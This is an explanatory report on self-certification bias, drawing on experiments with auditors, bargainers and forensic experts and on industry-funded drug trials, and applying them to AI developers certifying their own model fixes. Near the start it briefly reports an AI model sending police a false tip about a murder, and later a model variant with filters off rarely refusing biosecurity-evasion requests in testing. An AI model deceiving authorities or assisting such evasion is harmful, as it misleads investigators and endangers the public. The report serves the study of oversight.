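# Evidence on self-certification bias from auditing, pharmaceuticals and engineering

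## What self-certification bias is and how it is measured

Self-certification bias is the tendency of people or organisations with a stake in an outcome to judge their own work more favourably than a reviewer without that stake would. Researchers have studied it mostly in fields where someone has to certify that a drug works, that a company's financial controls are sound, or that an aircraft is fit to fly. AI developers now make similar declarations when they find that a model does something harmful, change the model or the safeguards around it, and declare the problem fixed. Outsiders then have to decide how far to discount that declaration.

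On 9 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*). Anthropic said it was modifying its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which is weaker than promising to eliminate it. If the company later announced that the behaviour was gone, the people making the announcement would know the model better than anyone outside, but they would also have the most to gain from a favourable finding. Evidence from older industries helps in judging such a claim only where it can separate the effect of the certifier's knowledge, which makes the claim more credible, from the effect of its interest in the result, which makes the claim less credible.

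Self-certification bias is the difference between the verdict a reviewer gives with a stake in the outcome and the verdict the same reviewer would have given without one, for the same object and test results. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe both verdicts. Mistakes alone are not a sign of bias, since reviewers without a stake make them too. A reviewer can also be biased without lying. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's private judgements leaned the same way as their public ones, so they apparently believed their own slanted assessments.

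### Who does the checking

A self-certification is a declaration, by whoever made or repaired a thing, that it meets a requirement. The term departs from the international vocabulary for this field, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which calls a maker's own statement a "declaration" and reserves "certification" for statements by outside parties. The same vocabulary treats an outside consultant who works under the maker's control as part of the maker, so a maker who hires one is still self-certifying.

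Many firms give the checking to a separate in-house team, and these teams vary a good deal in how separate they are. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and form their own view of it, preferably with their own tools. Managerial independence means that they decide what to test and how. Financial independence means that someone outside the development programme controls their budget. NASA's software handbook uses much the same division, with "cost" in place of "financial".

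By this measure, an in-house team that answers to a different manager from the developers keeps some technical and managerial independence, while a team that answers to the same manager has, strictly speaking, none of the three. The committee thought both kinds of team were open to peer pressure, but also that in-house checkers save time and money because they know the system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies. They regard an internal audit department, on its own, as too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance.

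In a client-paid check, the party under review chooses and pays the outside body that checks it. Financial auditing works this way, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's difficulties to companies hiring, paying and even firing their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that even with a fixed fee, an auditor may suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable result.

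In the strict sense, an independent check is made by someone who did not do the work and who neither gains nor loses by the verdict. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from another party's authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm with its own offices and management is independent in the ISO/IEC sense, but it may not be impartial, so its check may not meet the strict definition.

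The stake need not be money. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) lists five threats to an accountant's judgement, and all five apply easily to a software team. An engineer may hold shares in the company (self-interest) or may have designed the fix under test (self-review). Someone who has spent months defending the model in public may keep defending it (advocacy). A reviewer may like and trust the colleagues who did the work (familiarity), or fear the manager who has promised a launch date (intimidation).

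### Where a stake can enter

A certifier's stake in the result can influence at least six decisions, most of them made before the signature, which is the visible part of certification.

Testing a model fix requires someone to choose which prompts to try, how often to try them, and which safeguards to switch on. Easy tests produce a clean result even when everyone reads the results correctly. Industry-funded drug trials are the best-studied example of this. Someone must then interpret the results, and many of them require judgement. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in its first sentence and answer half of it in the next. Someone must also grade the severity of any remaining faults. If the release rules block only "critical" faults, a fault graded "moderate" does not prevent release.

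People stop looking for a fault once they declare it repaired, so it matters a great deal who runs the last test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which an outside group ran it. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that an early variant of OpenAI's model, with the separate filtering software switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Some doubt about the repair remains, because passing the test that exposed a fault is weaker evidence than passing a new one.

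Signing off commits the organisation to a team's opinion, and deadline pressure is greatest at this point. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or to sign off early. A firm that wants an outside opinion has to hire someone and set the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AI developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, proposes that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it has sold services.

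Bias at an early step is hard to catch at a later one, because an impartial signatory who sees only the results of a lenient test will sign in good faith.

### What a lenient checker costs

In an invented example, a developer makes 100 fixes, of which 20 are faulty, and all 80 sound ones pass the check. Certifying a faulty fix as sound is a false clearance. A checker who does this for 10% of the faulty fixes lets 2 through, so 2 of the 82 certified fixes (2.4%) are faulty. A checker who does it for 30% lets 6 through, so 6 of the 86 certified fixes (7.0%) are faulty. If the checkers differ only in that the second has a stake in the outcome, the bias is the difference between their false-clearance rates, which is 20 percentage points.

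For the general case, let *q* be the share of fixes that are faulty, *c* the share of faulty fixes that the checker clears, and *s* the share of sound fixes that pass. Then

faulty share among certified fixes = *qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*s*)

In the example, *s* is 1. A checker who also rejects sound fixes does worse on this measure. With *c* at 10% and *s* at 90%, 2 of 74 certified fixes are faulty, or 2.7%. The result depends heavily on *q*, as these figures (with *s* at 1) show.

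| Share of fixes that are faulty | Faulty among certified, if the checker clears 10% of faulty fixes | Faulty among certified, if the checker clears 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 23.1% |

The same leniency adds about one faulty fix per hundred certificates when repairs nearly always work, and fourteen when half of them fail. So an outsider deciding how far to discount a declaration needs to know both how lenient the checker is and how often repairs of that kind fail. Studies of bias can measure only the leniency. The failure rate has to come from engineering evidence, and for a new kind of repair it may be unknown.

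### Why a high pass rate does not prove bias

An observer of the two invented checkers would see one pass 82 fixes in 100 and the other pass 86. That gap is small, given that the share of bad certificates differs nearly threefold, and a difference in the batches could also explain it. If the strict checker received a better batch, with just under 16 faulty fixes in 100, it would also pass 86, and only 1.8% of those certificates would be bad.

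Real self-certifiers may have better products, particularly where a regulator lets only firms with good records self-certify. They may also know more than outside assessors. An engineer who built a system can sometimes see that an alarming result comes from a quirk of the test. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside assessors of AI models often lack the access they need to assess the risk.

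Self-certifiers may also have easier cases, sometimes by law. Under the European Union's CE marking rules, which Brundage and colleagues describe, manufacturers may declare that their own products comply, but for high-risk products an accredited outside body must review the design and verify the declaration. Self-certified products are therefore less dangerous to begin with, and should have a better safety record even if every manufacturer judged impartially.

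An unfavorable verdict does not show that a self-assessment was unbiased, either. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision is evidence that a developer can reach an unwelcome verdict on its own work, but it does not show whether the bar was where a disinterested reviewer would have put it, since a model can also fail a lowered bar.

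### Which studies can tell the difference

Study designs differ in how many of these innocent explanations they can exclude. Here they are from strongest to weakest on that one criterion.

1. Random assignment. Researchers draw lots to decide which cases get a reviewer with a stake and which get one without. Chance then spreads good products and easy cases evenly over both groups, apart from luck, which a large enough sample makes small. Such studies are rare outside the laboratory, because firms and regulators seldom let a lottery choose the inspector, though an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, came close to exactly that.

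2. Same-object comparison. Interested and disinterested reviewers judge the very same item, so neither product quality nor difficulty can explain a gap between their verdicts. Knowledge still can. If an engineer rates a repair higher than an outsider does, the engineer may be the one who is right, and only some later test of the repair will tell.

3. Natural experiment. A law or an accident changes who does the checking, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A rule that exempts companies below a certain size from outside audit, for example, lets researchers compare firms just above the line with firms just below it. The comparison is good only if nothing else changes at the same line.

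4. Matched comparison. Researchers pair self-certified items with independently checked ones that look alike in size, age, type and so on. Matching takes care of the differences somebody recorded and does nothing about the rest.

5. Plain association. Researchers compare the pass rates of self-certifiers with those of everyone else. All the explanations in the previous section remain open.

6. Accident inquiry. Investigators work backwards from a failure. They have no comparison group, they know how the story ended, and nobody commissions an inquiry into the self-certified product that worked.

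This order does not rank the evidence by usefulness. An inquiry with access to internal emails can show who pressured whom and at which step, which an average over a thousand firms does not show. A large, careful matched comparison may also deserve more weight than a laboratory experiment on eighty students with five dollars at stake. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that medicine has often put randomised trials first, but they judge the science of AI evaluation too immature for that and accept a broader range of evidence, including historical cases. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats a case history as if it were a trial.

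### How studies express the size of a bias

A risk ratio is the share of one group that has an outcome divided by the share of another group that has it. An odds ratio is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, where the odds are the number of cases with the outcome divided by the number without it.

Suppose 20% of untreated patients have a heart attack, so their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In trials run by researchers with no stake in the result, a drug lowers the odds to 0.20, which is a risk of 16.7%. The odds ratio is 0.80 (0.20 / 0.25) and the risk ratio is 0.83 (16.7 / 20). In the manufacturer's own trials of the same drug, the odds fall to 0.18, a risk of 15.3%, and the odds ratio is 0.72. To compare the two sets of trials, researchers divide the manufacturer's odds ratio by the other one, which gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (0.72 / 0.80). A value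 below 1 means the benefit was larger in the manufacturer's trials.

Although a ratio of 0.90 is close to 1, in this example the manufacturer's trials show the drug preventing about 4.7 heart attacks per 100 patients, some 40% more than the roughly 3.3 in the disinterested trials. But both odds ratios are estimates, and dividing one by the other combines their errors, so it takes many trials to distinguish a ratio of 0.90 clearly from 1.

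Odds ratios can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a gap look larger than it is. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when an event is rare, but most items pass certification, so the two can differ widely. If self-certifiers pass 90% of items and outsiders pass 80%, the risk ratio is 1.13 while the odds ratio is 2.25 (odds of 9 against odds of 4). Reading 2.25 as "more than twice as likely to pass" would greatly overstate a gap of ten percentage points.

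Odds do have one advantage for deciding how far to discount a declaration. In every row of the table, whether 5% of the fixes are faulty or half of them, tripling the false-clearance rate triples the odds that a certified fix is faulty. In the invented example, those odds are 2 to 80 with the strict checker and 6 to 80 with the lenient one.

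## How a stake changes a reviewer's judgement: experiments

People who want a particular answer read ambiguous evidence in its favour, often without noticing. Psychologists call this bias motivated judgement; unlike lying, it is sincere. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early demonstration from 1954, in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a contentious football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Each team's supporters counted fewer infractions by their own side than the opposing supporters did.

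The slant seems to come from which evidence people attend to and how they weigh it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. Moore and colleagues add that people afterwards think of arguments for their own side more easily, even when they are asked for a neutral opinion. They also suggest that people who have defended a position in public adjust their beliefs to match, to avoid thinking of themselves as hypocrites.

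Lying and motivated judgement need different remedies. Heavy penalties can deter liars, but they do much less about sincere reviewers, who don't realise they are biased. Moore and colleagues make this objection to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the criminal penalties for accounting fraud in the United States. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their knowledge.

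Experimenters can distinguish deliberate slanting from sincere bias by asking reviewers for a private answer and paying them for accuracy. A reviewer who slanted their judgement on purpose then has reason to correct it, while one who believes the slanted judgement will keep it.

### One case file, two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then tried to settle, paying legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree.

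In the team's experiments with such case files, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants. Both players knew they had identical papers, and both earned more by guessing correctly, so unbiased readers would have given about the same answer on average whichever side they were on.

The 1997 follow-up by Babcock and colleagues used the same lawsuit with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grades. In the 26 pairs who played the ordinary version, plaintiffs expected an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Of these pairs, 35% failed to settle within half an hour.

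### Learning the stake before or after judging

The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, while others found out after reading it and making their guesses, just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Babcock's team had expected this because they theorized that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made.

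In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Telling players their roles early again reduced settlements, but by substantially less than in the original. The new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect over that of a real effect. They still call the replication a success, because the results went in the same direction as the original. They also found that the drop in settlements was entirely explained by the self-serving weight players gave to the legal arguments, which fits the proposed mechanism. The direction of the timing effect therefore has some support, but its size is in doubt.

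Gneezy and colleagues applied the same idea to paid advice in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission if they chose a particular one. Those who learned of the commission before assessing the investments recommended the one that carried the commission more often than those who learned of it afterwards. Greed alone would not explain the difference, since both groups could earn the commission. Advisers who had already formed an opinion apparently found it harder to talk themselves out of it.

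This suggests that reviewers should record their judgement before they learn who stands to gain from it. Engineers know who pays their salary, but a manager can withhold other facts, such as which test results come from the repaired version or whether a launch depends on the results. The team can also write down the pass criteria before anyone sees a result.

Changing the order of a reviewer's tasks may do little once the reviewer knows the stake. In an experiment by Moore and colleagues, some professional auditors worked out the right accounting themselves before assessing the client's version, while the others assessed the client's version first. The order made no detectable difference, but all the auditors knew from the start whom they were working for.

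### Auditors and hired advisers

That experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear solution. Half were told that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor who was considering buying a stake. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). This gap of eight percentage points is a little over a third of a standard deviation, because individual auditors varied a good deal.

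The auditors' own valuations tended in the same direction, but less clearly. The paper reports a p-value of 0.081, above the usual threshold of 0.05. However, the test statistic printed beside it implies a p-value of about 0.046, so either the reported p-value or the test statistic must be wrong.

This evidence is modest, but the pressure towards bias was also weak. The auditors were only told about an imaginary employer, and had no fee at stake or client to face. They also had reason to be on guard, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Age and experience made no difference to their answers.

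Moore's team then ran two experiments with members of the public to find out what caused the slant. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation of the company. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

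In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the prospect of more work from the client. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee gave valuations that favoured their clients. But only 56 people played agents, across six combinations of side and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

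The other experiment kept the fee flat and varied how well agents knew their clients. Valuations again differed depending on which side the agent represented, at $16.5 million for one side and $11.3 million for the other. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but chance could explain that (p = 0.11).

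People with nothing financial to gain from a slanted answer still gave one. A company that removes bonuses for passing a repair therefore has not removed the stake if the reviewer still works on the repair team's behalf. The agents also underestimated their own bias. In the payment experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

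### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Daniel Murrie of the University of Virginia and colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments. In Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists believed they were consulting on a real legal matter. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The experts took free training in two standard risk assessments, and three weeks later returned to score sex offenders' files for $100 each. A lawyer spent 15 minutes with them, posing as prosecution counsel to half and defence counsel to the rest. All the experts then scored the same main files. Only four guessed they were in an experiment.

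Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits, than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The gap reached a *d* of 0.85, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At that value, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts do.

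The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, a more structured instrument that leaves less to the evaluator's judgement. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives Static-99R values of 0.14 to 0.42, none of them statistically significant, compared with 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant PCL-R results.

A court usually hears one expert from each side, so Murrie's team also compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert. In 29% of pairings, the prosecution expert scored the same offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R. Ordinary measurement error would produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairings. The usual cutoff for considering an offender dangerous is 30, so six points can matter a great deal to an offender. The Association for Psychological Science's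 *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed the bias.

Random assignment matters here because lawyers in real cases choose their experts. Short cites an earlier study of 23 Texas trials, also by Murrie's team, that found a larger gap on the PCL-R, 1.03. Some of that gap could come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts, and some from experts choosing which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would accept work from the defence but not from the prosecution, and as a group they opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any party. The randomised experiment excludes both kinds of selection and still finds a substantial effect.

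Later experiments on experts have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous child abuse case, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.060), although the defence group gave the lowest. The groups did differ slightly in which evidence they found most compelling (p = 0.047). Both results are so close to the significance threshold that I would not make much of only one being significant. The sample also fell short of the planned 206 people. Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier projects that used the same materials and letters, only one of which induced allegiance to a side.

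### Warnings, checklists and disclosure

Telling people about the bias does not seem to remove it. When Babcock's team warned the players in their lawsuit experiment about self-serving judgements, the players expected the bias in their opponents but not in themselves. Similarly, when Murrie asked his experts who was most at risk, public employees named private practitioners and older experts named younger ones. Short found no benefit from reminding people of an expert witness's duty to be impartial, but with only 38 participants the experiment could have detected only a large one.

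Asking people to look for weaknesses in their own case worked much better in the 1997 lawsuit experiment. Before negotiating, 23 pairs read that disputants often overlook such weaknesses, and then listed their own. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The instructions hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and some participants may have given it for that reason.

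More elaborate versions of the same idea have had disappointing results. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants fill in a grid that set each piece of evidence against three competing explanations, but the grid made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence. Listing what could be wrong with a repair before signing takes a reviewer a few minutes and may help, but it does not replace review by someone without a stake.

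Disclosure is a common remedy, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. They inflated their advice more when the guessers knew about this incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once the client has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect from the client.

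Later work suggests that this depends on the setting. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, the prospect of disclosing it led many to avoid it. Cain's dissertation considers which organisational contexts might ease or worsen the problems with disclosure. An employee assigned to check a colleague's repair can seldom decline the conflict, so the coin jar experiment is probably the closer parallel. Readers who are told that a developer tested its own fix have a reason to discount the result, but they don't know by how much.

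### From small tasks to professional work

A $3 bonus may be too small to make anyone think hard, and unlike a professional, a student playing a defendant has no training, written procedure or licence to lose. Professionals' procedures probably help where they leave less to judgement, as the smaller gap on the Static-99R suggests.

Experience alone looks less promising. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students, note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements among practising lawyers too. Babcock and colleagues explain that practice may not cure this bias because a lawyer would have to lose repeatedly, blame their own forecasts rather than the judges, and then correct for it. Moore and colleagues see a similar weakness in legal liability, because an auditor deals with the client every day, while punishment is unlikely and years away.

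These experiments may also understate the effect. Murrie's experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer they had never met, while an engineer may have worked beside the repair team for years. However, most of the experiments deliberately used cases with no clear answer, and a repair that plainly fails its test leaves less room for interpretation. I therefore have some confidence that the effect runs in the same direction among professional reviewers, but very little that it is the same size.

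None of these participants had made the thing they were judging. A study in forensic psychology looked at people who had, though it was not an experiment. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 in studies by the tools' own authors and at 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The difference remained when the original validation studies were excluded. The tools' authors may have judged their own work generously, or they may have known better how to use the tools.

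## Choosing what to test and publish: industry-funded drug trials

A drug company assembles the evidence on its own drug, whereas the auditors, bargainers and forensic psychologists in the laboratory experiments all judged evidence that someone else had assembled. The company chooses the rival treatment, the patients and the measure of success, and for a long time it could also choose which finished trials to disclose. If those choices favour the drug, even an impartial reader of the results will overrate it.

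Drug companies have a large stake in trial results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that an average late-stage trial costs $35 million and that industry funds 70% of trials. Companies often take part in the research as well as funding it. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that, among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 59% had authors from industry and 47% had industry analysts. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting trials, gives an example in which the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing.

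### Ways to shape an honest trial

A new drug looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can accurately show that a drug has an effect, but they leave open whether a competitor's drug works better. Using a placebo is not misleading in itself, since the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers test new antidepressants against both a placebo and the standard treatment.

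Sponsors can also influence a trial's result through their choice of doses and patients. Too low a dose makes a rival drug look ineffective, and too high a dose gives its users side effects. Oostrom recounts a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 an unsponsored meta-analysis (a pooling of trials on the same question) concluded that the herb beat placebo in mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran its own trial and found that the herb did not work for major depression. The paper on Pfizer's trial criticized the earlier work for using inadequate antidepressant doses. A critic replied that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates did not recommend it for such patients. Both conclusions may be correct, because they concern different patients.

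The sponsor also decides what counts as success. Merck ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx with the stated aim of showing that it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, another painkiller. Other trials measure a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test result, instead of something patients would notice, such as a heart attack. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined trials from three leading medical journals. In company-funded trials, the treatment multiplied the odds of a favourable outcome by 3.72 when the outcome was a surrogate and by 1.50 when it was a clinical one. The gap was much smaller in trials with other funding, at about 1.6 against 1.27. But the trials covered different treatments, so companies may have had strong drugs in the fields where surrogates are usual.

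After a trial, researchers must decide which patients to count. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone assigned to a drug, while a per-protocol analysis drops patients who did not follow the treatment plan. Dropping them can make a drug look better than it is, since people often stop taking a medicine that isn't helping. In the company-funded trials that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado pooled, the odds ratio was 1.92 per protocol and 1.74 by intention to treat. The two figures hardly differed in the other trials. This is only weak evidence, because the margins of error overlap.

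After a trial, a company can leave disappointing results unpublished, report only some outcomes, or publish a favorable result several times. Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* lists all three. The conclusion can also depend on who writes it, since the same modest benefit can lead one author to recommend the drug and another to ask for more research.

Each of these choices can have a good scientific reason, so a reader can seldom tell from a single trial whether the sponsor's interest determined it. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many trials.

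### How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

The best-known review of how industry sponsorship relates to study results is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers combined 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021). The reviewers also graded their certainty in each main finding.

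| Finding, industry compared with other sponsors | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is almost useless because its confidence interval includes both a large bias towards the sponsor and a large bias against it.

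Standard quality checks did not reveal the difference. Industry studies did no worse than other studies on random assignment, patient follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who received which treatment (risk ratio 1.25, 1.05 to 1.50). Cochrane concluded that there is an industry bias that these checks cannot explain.

The 1.27 ratio could still arise without bias if companies invest in drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. Cochrane's reviewers also wanted to compare the size of the reported benefits, but the 19 papers with such data were too different to combine. Their figures therefore show how often studies favour the sponsor, but not how much those studies exaggerate the benefits.

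A recent null result shows how inconclusive such counts can be. In *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain After Third Molar*, Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026) examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241). But their test compared four groups at once, and the largest group, 42% of the trials, did not report their funding. Of the sponsored trials, 87% had a statistically significant result, compared with 78% of those reported as having no industry funding. Comparing only these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.05.

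That gap is not good evidence of bias either, because the sponsored trials were larger, with a median of 199 patients against 60 in the unsponsored ones, and more of them used a placebo (88% against 58%). A large trial that compares a drug with a placebo will often reach significance even if nobody slants anything. Rufato and colleagues also found no link between sponsorship and selective reporting of outcomes, but they could check only the 70 trials with an accessible registered protocol.

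### The same drugs under different funders

Oostrom avoided the problem of better drugs and weaker rivals by comparing trials of the same two drugs, which are often run by parties with different interests in which one wins. For example, researchers tested the antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, a rival company's drug, in many trials between Effexor's introduction in 1993 and the late 2000s. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only 1 of the 3 with other funding. Three trials are very few. Even if funding made no difference, Effexor would win at most one of those three by chance about 12% of the time.

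Oostrom's full study started from two comprehensive meta-analyses of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Its main analysis uses 509 published double-blind, randomized trials with 1,215 arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed one of its authors, supplied the data from its website, or appears in an author's declared interests.

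The sponsorship effect for a pair of treatments is the drug's advantage in trials sponsored by its maker minus its advantage in trials without the maker's involvement. In sponsored trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker's involvement, 25% responded to the drug and 23% to placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect was therefore 14 points. Subtracting the placebo response matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more on placebo too. The sponsorship effect was positive in 31 of 42 such combinations of treatments.

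To average over all the pairs, Oostrom fitted an equation of this form:

reported efficacy = *a* + *b* × sponsored + *g* + controls + error

Here *sponsored* is 1 if the maker of the arm's drug sponsored the trial and 0 if not. The term *g* is a separate constant for each drug in each pairing, so *b* only compares results for the same drug against the same comparator. The controls are the year of publication and the rating scale.

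The estimate of *b* is 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The average arm beat its placebo, or the least effective drug in its trial, by 0.35, so the sponsorship effect is about half the average advantage. These standard deviations measure the spread of results between trial arms, not between patients, so 0.17 is not comparable with the *d* values for forensic experts. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial; the average likelihood was 39%. These figures come from the February 2024 manuscript. The article that Oostrom published in the *Journal of Political Economy* later that year has essentially the same abstract, without figures.

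The effect was still 0.145 when Oostrom used only trials from after approval. This check matters because timing could produce a similar pattern. If a drug wins approval thanks to lucky early trials, which its maker usually runs, later trials by others will look worse even if everyone is impartial. The effect fell to 0.10 when larger trials received more weight, which suggests that small trials contribute a good deal of it. For antipsychotics alone, it was 0.09 and not statistically significant, so the finding is mainly about antidepressants.

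The design is close to a same-object comparison, but each funder tests the drugs on different patients. Oostrom also analyzed trials without restricting them to identical pairs, and found that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. Cochrane's 1.27 can include both effects, which the 0.17 excludes.

### Trials that nobody saw

Suppose a company honestly runs four trials of a drug that is exactly as good as its rival. By chance, the drug scores better in two trials, by 3 points and 1 point, and worse in the other two by the same margins, so the average difference is zero. If the company publishes only the two favorable trials, readers will see an average advantage of 2 points, even though both results are reported accurately.

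Oostrom found signs of this in 77 unpublished trials known from regulators, registries and company files. When a sponsored drug did better by one standard deviation, its trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Estimating how much of the sponsorship effect selective publication explains requires a guess about the trials that remain hidden. Adding the known unpublished trials to the analysis reduced the effect by 20%. Oostrom also looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, before their results were known, and found results for only 23% of them. That suggests that researchers ran roughly four trials for every one with visible results. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, the reduction is about 50%. If every trial in the whole sample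 represents four, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the reduction is about 90%.

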